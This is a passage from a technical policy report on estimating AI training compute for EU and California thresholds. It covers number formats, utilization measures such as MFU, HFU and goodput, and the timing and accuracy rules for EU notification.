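Few training runs use one format throughout. DeepSeek did most of V3's large matrix multiplications in FP8 but kept attention and several sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. Developers may also change format partway through a run. Using several formats doesn't change the architecture-based count, but the hardware-based count has to use a separate peak throughput for each part of the run.

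When the format changes between phases, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for each phase's format. Suppose the developer in the example trains in FP8 for 80 days and then in BF16 for 20, at 40% utilization throughout. The first phase uses 2.21 × 10^26 operations and the second uses 2.8 × 10^25, for a total of 2.49 × 10^26. Using the FP8 peak for all 100 days would overstate the total by 11%, and using the BF16 peak would understate it by 44%.

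Formats that alternate within each training step need more care, because the ordinary average of the peaks is usually wrong. If half of the operations are in BF16 and half in FP8, the BF16 half takes twice as long. The effective peak is the harmonic mean:

2 / (1/10^15 + 1/(2 × 10^15)) = 1.33 × 10^15 FLOP/s

At 40% utilization, the 100-day total is 1.84 × 10^26. The ordinary average of 1.5 × 10^15 would be right only if the chips spent equal time on each format.

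Erben and colleagues give different advice for a chip that runs several jobs at once, such as training in FP16 while answering users in FP8. The chip's utilization figure doesn't separate the two jobs, so they recommend assuming the smallest format and using that format's peak rate. They acknowledge that this may overstate the total but consider that acceptable for a rule about risk.

This method can greatly overstate the count. It uses the peak speed of the smallest format, which is the highest, so it counts every second of 16-bit work as 8-bit work done at twice the speed. If almost all the work was 16-bit training, the result is nearly double the true count. With FP4 as the smallest format, it could be nearly four times the true count. The 8-bit work in the example is also inference for users, which doesn't belong in the total. A regulator might use the method to get an upper limit, but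 a developer that knows its own jobs has no reason to report that figure. The advice also covers only chips that several jobs share, so it shouldn't be applied to an ordinary run that mixes formats.

### One multiplication in six passes

A TPU's matrix units don't multiply 32-bit numbers directly. For 32-bit multiplication, the software splits each number into BF16 pieces, multiplies the pieces separately and adds up the results. Splitting each number into a large piece and a small one gives four products. The software skips the product of the two small pieces, which barely affects the answer, and makes three passes through the matrix unit. For nearly full 32-bit precision, it splits each number into three pieces and computes only the six most important of the nine products.

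The chip performs six multiplications for each one in the model's design. If the entire 40,000-chip run used six passes, the hardware would perform 1.38 × 10^26 BF16 operations, which is above California's threshold. The architecture-based count would be a sixth of that, 2.3 × 10^25, which is well below the threshold.

The laws don't address how to count a 32-bit multiplication that a chip carries out in several BF16 passes. Each pass is itself a floating-point operation, and SB 53 has no exclusion for extra passes. In the EU, the better reading is probably that the multiplication counts once. The Commission wants precision to make no difference, and a chip with true 32-bit multipliers would do the same calculation in one operation. Counting the passes would give two identical models different totals because of the chips they were trained on. The extra passes also resemble recomputation,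 which the Commission excludes, because both add work without adding training.

The effect should be small in practice, because a developer would use six passes only where precision matters most. If 1% of a model's multiplications use six passes, the hardware performs 5% more operations than the architecture-based count includes.

### Training with one or two bits

BitNet, a family of models from Microsoft researchers, restricts most parameters to −1 and +1, or in later versions to −1, 0 and +1. Multiplying a number by such a parameter means adding the number, subtracting it or skipping it. BitNet b1.58 2B4T (2025) has two billion parameters and was trained on four trillion tokens. Its developers reported that it performed similarly to ordinary models of the same size.

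Erben and colleagues suggest that for such models the coefficient in the architecture formula could fall from 6 to as low as 0.16. They get this number by comparing energy use. By the BitNet researchers' figures for a 30-billion-parameter model, a 16-bit multiplication and addition take 7.66 picojoules, and the BitNet equivalent takes 0.20. Dividing 6 by the ratio of the two, 38.3, gives about 0.16.

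An operation that takes less energy is still one operation. The same study says elsewhere that all operations should count equally regardless of precision, and if energy mattered, FP8 training would need a discount too. A footnote describes 0.16 as an estimate for inference, though the 6 in the original formula includes the backward pass. If 0.16 were applied to training, a model that took 10^26 operations under the normal formula would come out at about 2.7 × 10^24, below even the EU threshold.

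The study's better advice for these models is to count the operations the chips actually perform. With parameters of −1 and +1, a forward pass needs about P additions per token instead of 2P operations. Carrying the error back through the layers takes another P. Working out how to adjust the parameters still takes 2P, because that step multiplies two sets of ordinary numbers. The coefficient would therefore be about 4.

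Even that requires a chip built to skip the multiplications. On today's accelerators, developers typically train such models by rounding the parameters and then multiplying in an ordinary format, so the chips still perform about 6P operations per token. The energy savings come when people run the finished model on suitable software or hardware.

### Export controls weight by bit length

US export rules for chips adjust for number format by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. A chip that reaches 2 × 10^15 at 8 bits has a TPP of 2,000 × 8, which is also 16,000. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

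The Commerce Department simplified its chip controls by basing them on this measure in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Companies applying for a license to export AI chips must still add up the TPP of every chip, according to a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026.

An older measure shows why the department cares about bit length. Until 2006, the department rated computers by a formula that gave too much weight to operations on short numbers. A 32-bit operation counted for two thirds of a 64-bit one, although a machine could often do twice as many 32-bit operations. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the result as inflation from "short word length operands". The new formula counted only 64-bit floating-point speed.

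A training threshold could use the same weighting. California's threshold of 10^26 operations, at 16 bits each, would become 1.6 × 10^27 bit-operations. The 40,000-chip run would come to 2.2 × 10^27 bit-operations after 100 days in either BF16 or FP8, so an official checking the count from hardware records wouldn't need to know which format the developer used.

But weighting would also put the same model over or under the threshold depending on its number format. The model with 600 billion active parameters and 38.4 trillion tokens would be over the weighted threshold if trained in BF16. In FP8, its weighted count would be 1.1 × 10^27, which is under. Whether that is a sensible result depends on how much worse the FP8 model is.

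### How much an 8-bit or 4-bit operation is worth

Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted a formula for this to 465 training runs. They tested it on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. In their formula, lower precision has the same effect as removing parameters. A model with N parameters stored in b bits performs like one with:

N × (1 − e^(−b/γ))

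Here γ is a constant that comes from the experiments, and similar factors apply to the other numbers in the model. If γ were 2.7, for example, the model would keep over 99% of its effective parameters at 16 bits, 95% at 8, 77% at 4 and 52% at 2. Going from 16 bits to 8 loses few effective parameters, but each further halving loses many more.

Kumar and colleagues assumed that the cost of an operation is proportional to its bits, as in TPP, and found that training at around 7 or 8 bits gave the best model for a given cost. This is consistent with counting an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, because training at 8 bits saves money only if each operation contributes nearly as much as it would at 16 bits.

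Larger experiments support this for FP8 but are less conclusive for FP4. Chmiel and colleagues did most of the arithmetic in FP4 in *FP4 All the Way* (2025). In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia used its own 4-bit format for most layers and BF16 for about 16% of layers.

| Experiment | Comparison | Model size | Tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishman and colleagues | FP8 with BF16 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | About equal |
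| DeepSeek, smaller test | FP8 with BF16 | 16 billion | 1.33 trillion | Loss within 0.25% |
| DeepSeek, larger test | FP8 with BF16 | 230 billion | 0.9 trillion | Loss within 0.25% |
| Chmiel and colleagues | FP4 with BF16 | 7 billion | 200 billion | Similar test scores |
| Nvidia | NVFP4 with FP8 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Loss under 1% higher for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end |

(DeepSeek's sizes are total parameters; the active ones are far fewer.)

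Loss falls so slowly with compute that closing a 1.5% gap can take a lot of extra training. Another of Nvidia's experiments gives a rough idea of how much. With an 8-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens, the loss was about 1.5% higher in NVFP4 than in BF16, and about 2.5% higher in MXFP4, a rival 4-bit format. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to catch up with the NVFP4 one. If closing each 1% gap in loss takes about 36% more training, closing the 1.5% gap between NVFP4 and BF16 would take about 60% more. Closing DeepSeek's gap of at most 0.25% would take up to about 8% more.

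By this estimate, it takes about 1.6 NVFP4 operations, or at most 1.08 FP8 operations, to match one BF16 operation. Equal counting treats one operation in either format as equivalent to one in BF16, while weighting by bit length requires four in NVFP4 or two in FP8. Equal counting is much closer to the estimate for FP8 and somewhat closer for NVFP4, where it overstates a model's effective training by about 60%. That figure may exaggerate the difference in capability, since Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.6% in both NVFP4 and FP8 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

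The MXFP4 result is also an argument against any weighting by bits. The two 4-bit formats have almost the same length and differ mainly in how they share scale factors, yet one needed a third more training than the other. Fair weights would have to be set separately for every format and training method, and they would go out of date whenever researchers improved a format or method.

All these comparisons used far less compute than the thresholds. The largest, Nvidia's 10-trillion-token run, took about 7 × 10^23 operations, or 7% of the EU threshold. Developers have done larger low-precision runs, but without publishing a matching 16-bit run. Meta pre-trained Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8. Nvidia pre-trained Nemotron 3 Super (2026), which has about 12 billion active parameters, on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4, using about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. If 4-bit training turns out to work much less well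 above 10^25 operations, the Commission would have a reason to discount FP4. The case for counting FP8 operations equally is already strong, and a discount would mostly let developers halve their legal totals without making their models noticeably weaker.

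## Utilization and the gap between two honest counts

A hardware-based count needs a utilization rate as well as the right peak speed and number format, and developers measure utilization in several ways. Two people can therefore count the same run, with the same chip and hour figures, and get totals that differ by half or more without either making an arithmetic mistake.

### MFU, HFU and goodput

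Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the number of operations the model strictly needs, divided by the number the chips could have done at peak in the same time. Google introduced the measure with PaLM, its 2022 large language model, according to the company's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4*. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) also includes operations that the chips repeated to save memory. Goodput is the share of a run's elapsed time that the chips spent on new, useful training steps.

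A developer can find MFU on a TPU run by timing the training steps, as Anantharaman (2023) explains in *Google Cloud demonstrates the world's largest distributed training job*. Suppose the 40,000-chip run from earlier sections processes 40 million tokens in each step, and a step takes 9 seconds. The model has 600 billion active parameters, so a step needs:

6 × 6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^7 = 1.44 × 10^20 operations

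In 9 seconds the chips could have performed 3.6 × 10^20 operations, so MFU is 40%. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass during the backward pass, they perform 8 operations per parameter instead of 6, so HFU is 53% for the same run at the same speed.

The developer can also measure the chips directly. Google's profiler reports how busy the matrix units were, but that figure includes recomputation and other work that wasn't strictly necessary for the model, so it is closer to HFU than to MFU.

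Measuring goodput requires a log of the whole run. The model in the example trains on 38.4 trillion tokens in 960,000 steps, which would take 100 days without interruptions. If the run takes 111 days, goodput is 90%, and average utilization over the 111 days is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%.

MFU also depends on how the developer counts attention operations. Anantharaman's formula assumes that the model compares each token with every other token in its context, but language models normally compare it only with earlier ones. The formula therefore counts about twice as many operations for these comparisons as this report's earlier estimate for long contexts. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, this multiplies MFU by about 1.04 at a context of 8,000 tokens and by about 1.4 at 131,000. Two developers could therefore report quite different MFUs for identical runs at long contexts.

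### What keeps chips below their peak

A matrix unit can only multiply numbers that have arrived from memory. Ironwood's peak is 2,307 trillion BF16 operations per second, but it can read only 7.3 trillion bytes per second, so it has to perform about 316 operations per byte to stay busy. The figure for TPU v2 was 66, by the specifications in the 2026 review by Jouppi and colleagues. Large matrix multiplications in pre-training easily reach 316, because the chip uses each parameter for thousands of tokens. Smaller operations, such as rescaling values, fall far short, and the matrix units may have to wait for them. More on-chip memory helps. In their TPU v4 paper, Jouppi and colleagues found that switching on an extra block of on-chip memory raised performance by 18% without changing the peak.

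Chips also lose time waiting for data from each other. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips have to exchange partial results within each step and combine their parameter adjustments at the end. The TPU v4 paper estimates the effect of replacing Google's links between chips with InfiniBand, a network common in Nvidia clusters. In simulations, one common type of exchange took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long. A whole model might slow down by as little as 10%, since communication takes up only part of the time.

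Padding wastes operations in a less visible way. Ironwood's matrix units work on blocks of 256 × 256 numbers. If a matrix is 300 numbers wide, the software fills it out with zeros to 512, and about 41% of the multiplications are wasted on those zeros. Attention in many models needs padding because it splits each token's numbers among several "heads", often of 128 or 64 numbers each. According to *Optimizing frontier model training on TPU v7x (Ironwood)*, a post on Google's developer forum, heads of these sizes leave half or more of the unit unused in one of attention's main multiplications. The profiler still counts the unit as busy, so padding raises a count based on the profiler but not one based on MFU.

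Failures lower goodput. In ordinary synchronous training, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken machine can stop thousands. The developer then reloads the last saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and repeats the steps completed since then. Reloading can also be slow. Anantharaman calculated that loading a 128-billion-parameter model separately into each of 199 TPU pods would take about 40 minutes. Google's engineers had one pod read the checkpoint and pass it to the others, which should take about 16 seconds.

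Such fixes can keep the losses small even when failures are common. Erben and colleagues say a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes. They also cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced the utilization of Meta's Llama 3 run by only about 1%.

### The arithmetic of recomputation

During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing all of them for a large model can take more memory than the chips have, so developers often discard many of them and recalculate them when the backward pass reaches the layers that produced them.

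Repeating the entire forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, so HFU is a third higher than MFU. The published benchmarks of Megatron, Nvidia's training software, included recomputation, so Google multiplied them by 0.75 (6/8) when it compared them with PaLM.

For PaLM, MFU was about 46% and HFU was 57.8%. The chips therefore performed about 25% more operations than the model needed, which suggests they repeated roughly three quarters of the forward pass.

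The European Commission lets providers leave out recomputation, so a developer that uses HFU in the hardware formula overstates its EU total. With full recomputation, the total is a third too high, and a model that needed 8 × 10^24 operations would be counted at 1.07 × 10^25, above the EU threshold.

California's SB 53 doesn't mention recomputation, so HFU is harder to rule out there. The statute refers to the quantity of computing power used, and the chips did perform the recomputed operations during training. But a developer with more memory could train the identical model without them. MFU is probably the better reading, though a model at 8 × 10^25 operations under MFU would be above 10^26 under HFU.

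### Reconciling the counts for PaLM

PaLM is long out of date, but few large training runs on in-house chips are as well documented. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) reports 540 billion parameters, all of them active, and a hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) of 57.8% on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. The model was trained on 780 billion tokens, according to *PaLM* (2023), a blog summary of the research paper. In an online comment, Heim quotes the paper as saying that training used 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for 336 hours, "including some downtime and repeated steps".

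The architecture-based count is simple:

6 × 5.4 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^11 = 2.5 × 10^24

For the hardware-based count, the hours add up to 8.4 million chip-hours, or 3.03 × 10^10 chip-seconds. At TPU v4's peak of 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 8.3 × 10^24 operations in that time. The total then depends on the utilization rate:

| Utilization rate | Hardware-based total | Compared with 2.5 × 10^24 |
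|---|---|---|
| 46%, PaLM's MFU | 3.8 × 10^24 | 52% higher |
| 50%, as in the Commission's own examples | 4.2 × 10^24 | 65% higher |
| 57.8%, PaLM's HFU | 4.8 × 10^24 | 90% higher |

Multiplying the published chip-hours, peak speed and MFU overstates the total compute by half, although all three inputs are correct. The MFU describes the chips' speed during normal training, while the hours also include time when they were stopped or repeating work. At 46% MFU, 6,144 chips would have needed about 38 days to process the 780 billion tokens, but the reported chip-hours are equivalent to 57 days on all of them.

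To match the architecture-based count, average utilization over all the hours must have been about 30%:

2.5 × 10^24 / 8.3 × 10^24 ≈ 0.30

So only about two thirds of the chip time went to new training steps at the normal speed, which is surprisingly low. Google later compared Gemini's recovery time with that of PaLM and PaLM 2, and reported that goodput on its largest training job had risen from 85% to 97% with Gemini. It didn't say whether the 85% was for PaLM or PaLM 2. If it was for PaLM, the other 15% accounts for less than half of the gap. Some of the rest may come from periods when the steps ran more slowly, such as the phase on fewer chips, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

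The utilization figures are probably speeds in normal running, not averages for the whole run. Jouppi and colleagues write that PaLM sustained 57.8% of peak "over 50 days", which matches the 1,200 hours on 6,144 chips. But 50 days at that rate, or 46% without recomputation, would produce about 3.4 × 10^24 useful operations, a third more than training the model required. The figures could be whole-run averages only if the chips never stopped and spent a quarter of their work on repeated steps.

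PaLM was well below every threshold that now applies to the largest models, but the same gap could matter for a bigger run. Tripling all the numbers gives an architecture-based count of 7.6 × 10^24 and a count from hours and MFU of 1.15 × 10^25, which are on opposite sides of the EU threshold. The error also exceeds the 30% margin the Commission allows.

Rules of thumb give more accurate estimates here than the published MFU. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues) recommended assuming 30% for large language models, which gives almost exactly the right answer for PaLM. Epoch AI now considers 30–50% typical of large distributed runs. For an outsider who has only the total hours, the lower part of that range seems safer, because total hours usually include some lost time.

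### What developers have disclosed since

Google has published goodput for its Gemini models but not MFU. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first version, defines goodput as "time spent computing useful new steps" divided by the job's elapsed time. Google says goodput rose to 97% because it kept spare copies of the model in the chips' memory, so training could resume without reading a checkpoint from storage.

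*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training across several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in different data centers. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Previously, each interruption could have meant waiting ten minutes or more for replacement machines. The new system paused for tens of seconds, then continued on the remaining chips at about 97% of full speed. With three interruptions an hour, a run would lose half its time under the old system and perhaps 2% under the new one.

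The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing, but about 4.5% of the steps they computed were replays or rollbacks. New steps therefore took up about 89% of the time:

0.934 × 0.955 ≈ 0.89

The 2026 review by Jouppi and colleagues gives Gemini 2.5's goodput as 93% and compares it with the first Gemini's 97%. By the 2023 report's definition, the figure should be 89%. The difference is small, but it shows that even documents from the same company can differ on whether goodput includes repeated steps.

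Neither Gemini report gives enough information for an outsider to repeat the PaLM calculation. That would take the number of chips, the length of the run, and either MFU or the numbers of active parameters and tokens.

Utilization figures are rare in general. When Epoch AI looked for a trend, it had estimates for only 22 models and found a slight increase over time. The table below combines Google's comparison with Anantharaman's result and the DeepSeek-V3 figure calculated earlier.

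| Run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Nvidia V100 | 21% |
| Gopher | 4,096 TPU v3 | 32% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2,240 Nvidia A100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Google's benchmarks | 64–2,048 TPU v4 | 44–56% |
| Google Cloud's benchmark | 256 TPU v5e | Up to 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | 17% of FP8 peak, 35% of BF16 peak |

These figures aren't fully comparable. PaLM's design let the chips calculate attention and the following layer at the same time, which made it faster than a standard model. Google ran its TPU v4 benchmarks on artificial data and didn't train the models to completion, so the results are of little use for estimating how much utilization is lost in a run of several months. The DeepSeek figure is an average over all the reported chip-hours, which lowers it relative to figures measured only during normal running.

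Anantharaman reports that in Google's largest public test, 50,944 TPU v5e chips training in INT8 reached 5.32 × 10^18 operations per second. That is 27% of their INT8 peak or 53% of their BF16 peak. Google Cloud calls the BF16 percentage "effective" utilization and notes that it can exceed 100%.

The table includes no large run on Ironwood or Amazon's Trainium chips. An official who applied these older figures to a new chip would be guessing, because a higher peak doesn't help much if memory and communication don't improve too.

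### Reinforcement learning uses the chips less fully

In pre-training, the model processes all the tokens in a text at once, because the text already exists. When it generates an answer, it must finish each token before starting the next. For each new token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory again but uses them only once for each answer it is writing.

A BF16 parameter takes up two bytes, and using it for one token takes two operations. A chip writing 32 answers at once therefore performs 32 operations for each byte of parameters it reads. Ironwood needs about 316 operations per byte to reach its peak, so it could reach at most about 10% of that peak. Writing more answers at once raises the limit, but the chip also has to store the context of every answer, and long chains of reasoning fill its memory quickly.

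Chips can also lose time between answers. Some attempts take much longer than others, and chips that finish early may have to wait for the rest. *Gemini 2.5* describes training on tasks that involve several actions and tool use. In these tasks, a chip may sit idle until a program returns its result. After each round of learning, the developer also has to copy the new parameters to the chips that generate the attempts.

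*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's own TPUs, provides some indirect evidence. It measured the share of allocated time that each kind of job spent making progress. The share was higher for training than for serving users, and it fluctuated the most for bulk inference, which means running a model on large batches of inputs. The share for bulk inference fell for several months as models grew, partly because Google had to split their parameters across more chips. Bulk inference is the closest of the three to generating attempts for reinforcement learning, though the study doesn't report reinforcement learning separately.

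Utilization can nearly double with the same model and chip, so even a rate measured on last year's software may be wrong. Sail Research's *Chasing Speed of Light on TPU v6e* reports raising MFU from 32% to 63% while serving Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, on Trillium chips. Serving includes reading prompts, which uses the chip much more fully than writing answers, so MFU during generation alone was probably lower.

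The effect on a whole project can be large. The earlier example of a model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning assumed that 1.5 × 10^25 of the latter went to generating attempts. Suppose each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, generation runs at 10% utilization and everything else at 40%:

| Work | Operations | Utilization | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
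| Pre-training | 7 × 10^25 | 40% | 2.03 million |
| Generating attempts | 1.5 × 10^25 | 10% | 1.74 million |
| Learning from attempts | 5 × 10^24 | 40% | 0.14 million |
| Total | 9 × 10^25 | 27% | 3.91 million |

Generation accounts for a sixth of the operations but 44% of the chip time. If the developer applied the pre-training rate of 40% to all 3.91 million chip-days, it would get 1.35 × 10^26 operations, well above California's threshold, when the true total is 10% below it. Applying the average rate of 27% to pre-training alone would understate that phase's operations by a third.

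Using a single utilization rate caused little error when pre-training took nearly all the compute. Now a developer needs a separate rate for each kind of work, and an outsider who doesn't know how many chip-days went to each can't choose a good average.

### Which rate fits the guidelines, and what to log

The European Commission's formula defines U as the average utilization "for the duration of use", without mentioning MFU or HFU. Two conditions follow from the rest of the guidelines. U has to leave out recomputation, and it has to cover the same hours as L, the duration. The rate that satisfies both is:

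U = operations that count / (chips × seconds × peak throughput)

If L runs from the start of training to the end, including stoppages, U is MFU multiplied by goodput. If L includes only the time spent on new steps, U is MFU alone. Using U from one definition with L from the other can also make the total too low. For PaLM, multiplying the 30% average by only the productive two thirds of the chip time would give 1.7 × 10^24 operations, a third less than training required.

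It is unclear whether repeated steps count. A step that the developer erased and ran again added nothing to the model's capabilities the first time, and repeating a step to check for faulty hardware looks like diagnostic work, so neither seems to count. But the Commission's general architecture formula multiplies the operations per pass by the number of passes "made during training", which, read literally, includes the erased ones. For Gemini 2.5, the choice would change the total by less than 5%, so a provider can safely use either reading if it records which one.

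Google already collects most of what it needs for U. Wongpanich and colleagues split the efficiency of its TPUs into three rates:

- Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's chip time in which a job has all the chips it needs.
- Runtime goodput is the share of that allocated time spent on progress that the job saved in a checkpoint.
- Program goodput compares the time the job would take at peak speed with the time it actually took.

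Multiplying the second and third rates gives a U that fits the chip time allocated to a job. Scheduling goodput should be included only if the hours cover the whole fleet. Google calculates program goodput before its compiler optimizes the program, so the rate excludes any recomputation that the compiler adds. It may still include recomputation that the developers wrote into the model's code, which they would have to subtract.

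A developer can't reliably reconstruct these rates after the run if it kept only the total hours and one MFU from a good week. For each phase of training, it should log:

- the number and type of chips in use, with the time of every change
- the step times, tokens per step and active parameters
- the number format of the main multiplications, and the peak speed used for it
- which parts of the forward pass the chips repeated
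- every stoppage, rollback and replay, with its length and cause
- for reinforcement learning, the tokens generated and the tokens used for learning, with separate chip time for each

Erben and colleagues would let developers submit averages instead of logs for every chip, since a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce too much data to manage. Averages are enough for U as long as the developer calculates them separately for each phase.

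The developer should also keep the profiler's readings as an independent check on its count. In the 40,000-chip example, with full recomputation, the matrix units should perform about 1.33 times as many operations as MFU implies, plus a little for padding. If the profiler showed twice as many, the developer would have to look for work missing from its count, such as a second model running in the same job.

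## When the estimate is due and how exact it must be

A developer can only keep such a log while the chips are running, but EU law usually requires a total before they start. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the AI Act's notification procedure as it stood in July 2026, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations or after "it becomes known" that it will. Most providers will know beforehand, so they will report a forecast.

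### The EU procedure

In its guidelines, the European Commission turns this into three steps:

1. Before the main pre-training run starts, the provider estimates the model's cumulative training compute.
2. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider notifies the Commission within two weeks.
3. If the estimate is lower, the provider tracks its actual and expected compute for the rest of the model's life, and notifies the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to.

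The reason given in one of the Act's recitals is that developers set chips aside in advance, so they can tell beforehand whether the model will cross the threshold.

The notification must give the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Providers submit it through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

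Requiring a forecast gives the Commission much earlier notice. In the earlier example, a 100-day run on 40,000 chips passes 10^25 operations after about 7 days. If the provider's two weeks to notify began only then, the notification would be due on about day 21. If the provider knew two weeks before training that the model would cross the threshold, the notification would be due by the day training starts.

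The third step can last for years, because the Commission treats everything a provider later does to a model as part of its lifecycle. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, releases it, and six months later adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.05 × 10^25. The later training should count even though Recital 111 only covers work done "prior to deployment", because the updated version is itself deployed after that training. The Commission also tells providers to keep monitoring after release, which would be pointless if later training never counted.

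The size of the total also affects a provider's chances of avoiding the extra duties. To judge whether a model is among the most advanced, the European Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, along with actual or forecast benchmark results. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 therefore has a better case than one at 10^26. Safety measures don't help, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

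If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the provider. The extra duties apply from when the model met the condition, not from the designation. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it doesn't require the list to include their training compute.

### When a developer can know

The Act doesn't define when it "becomes known" that a model will cross the threshold. In their study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues set out six points at which a developer could know:

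| Point | Time relative to training | What the developer has | Drawback as a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before | Design concepts, approximate parameter count, maximum available compute | Very uncertain |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Still quite uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Methods may still change |
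| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual chip use | Developer has already committed major resources |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | Final total | Too late for prevention |

(Scaling experiments are smaller training runs that help predict how the full-size model will behave.)

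Erben and colleagues recommend the fourth point, when the developer commits resources to pre-training. By then it has finished its scaling experiments and can estimate the total with high confidence, but it hasn't yet used most of the compute. It can also give the regulator enough information to check the estimate: the number and type of chips for each phase, the expected utilization and number format, and the shortest and longest likely training times. The Commission's guidelines require only the total and a description of the method.

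The study is inconsistent about when this point comes. Its summary says developers would typically know one to three weeks before pre-training, but elsewhere the study puts the final decision on compute three to four weeks before. The proposal therefore works better as a deadline tied to an event than as a fixed number of days.

That event is also harder to date for a company with its own chips. A developer that rents a cluster usually has a dated contract. Google can assign chips to a training run by an internal decision and reassign them the next day, so the date of commitment depends on which internal approval it treats as final.

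How early a developer can know whether a model will cross a threshold also depends on how far the model will be from it, a factor the study's table doesn't show. The developer of the 40,000-chip run would have to cut its planned compute by about 93% to stay below the EU threshold, so it could be nearly certain of crossing even during infrastructure planning. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP might not know until it had finished its scaling experiments.

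The Commission says a provider may have to notify early if it can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the condition. On a strict reading, a frontier developer's two-week notification period could start long before it commits its chips. But the guidelines only call for an estimate before the main run starts, and a provider that notified when it committed the chips would probably be safe.

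A single commitment point doesn't suit every kind of training. Some developers may update a model continuously, so compute builds up without a clear start or end. Erben and colleagues would require these developers to give notice when they commit to a training program that they expect to cross the threshold within a set period. If a company does a lot of further training on another company's model, Erben and colleagues would require notice once the combined compute is reasonably certain to cross the threshold.

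They also recommend two follow-up reports, one after training and another when the model is final. The Commission's notification steps include no routine follow-up, so the forecast could stay on file after the provider has a better figure. The provider must still keep its own documentation up to date.

### The 30% margin

Since forecasts are uncertain, the European Commission accepts any method whose result is, in the provider's "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. The margin applies to the total, so small components can be much less accurate. The model in the earlier example used 1.05 × 10^26 operations in total, of which 1.5 × 10^25 went to generating synthetic data. A 50% error in that figure would change the total by only 7%. Pre-training made up two thirds of the total, so a 45% error there would change the total by 30%, the full margin.

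If the estimate is 8 × 10^24, the true value could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 also has a range that includes the threshold.

Under the Commission's three steps, a provider compares the threshold with its estimate, not with either end of the estimate's range. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 doesn't have to notify but must keep monitoring. One that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 must notify, even though the true total might be only 8.4 × 10^24.

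A provider whose estimate turns out too low has no clear protection. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Act's threshold applies to the compute the provider actually used. If the model estimated at 8 × 10^24 actually took 1.04 × 10^25, the extra duties applied from the moment it met the condition. The Commission might well be lenient with a provider that had estimated carefully, but it hasn't promised to be. The provider's best defense would be a record of how it made the estimate.

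The phrase "best judgement" leaves several decisions to the provider, including how confident it must be that its estimate is within the margin. A provider that is 60% confident and one that is 95% confident could both say that their estimates qualify.

A provider may also have to decide which method to believe. Suppose its hardware-based count is 1.1 × 10^25 and its architecture-based count is 9 × 10^24. The two are within 30% of each other, so the guidelines, read literally, would let the provider report the lower figure and skip the notification. But it would struggle to defend that figure as its best judgement if it had reason to think the higher one was more accurate. When the two counts fall on opposite sides of the threshold and the provider can't explain the difference, notifying is the safer choice.

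The margin is also uneven, because it is a percentage of the estimate and not of the true total. If the true total is 10^25, acceptable estimates run from 7.7 × 10^24 (23% too low) to 1.43 × 10^25 (43% too high).

How easily a provider can meet the margin depends on what it has fixed in advance. If it plans to use a set number of chips for a set number of days and assumes 40% utilization, the forecast stays within the margin as long as actual utilization is between 28% and 52%. If it plans to train on a set number of tokens, utilization affects how long the run takes but not the total compute. Most of the error would then come from changes to the plan, such as more reinforcement learning than the provider expected.

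### The margin and the two counting methods

The margin is smaller than the usual gap between the two counting methods. That gap averaged a factor of 1.4 in the comparison by Erben and colleagues and was about 1.5 for PaLM.

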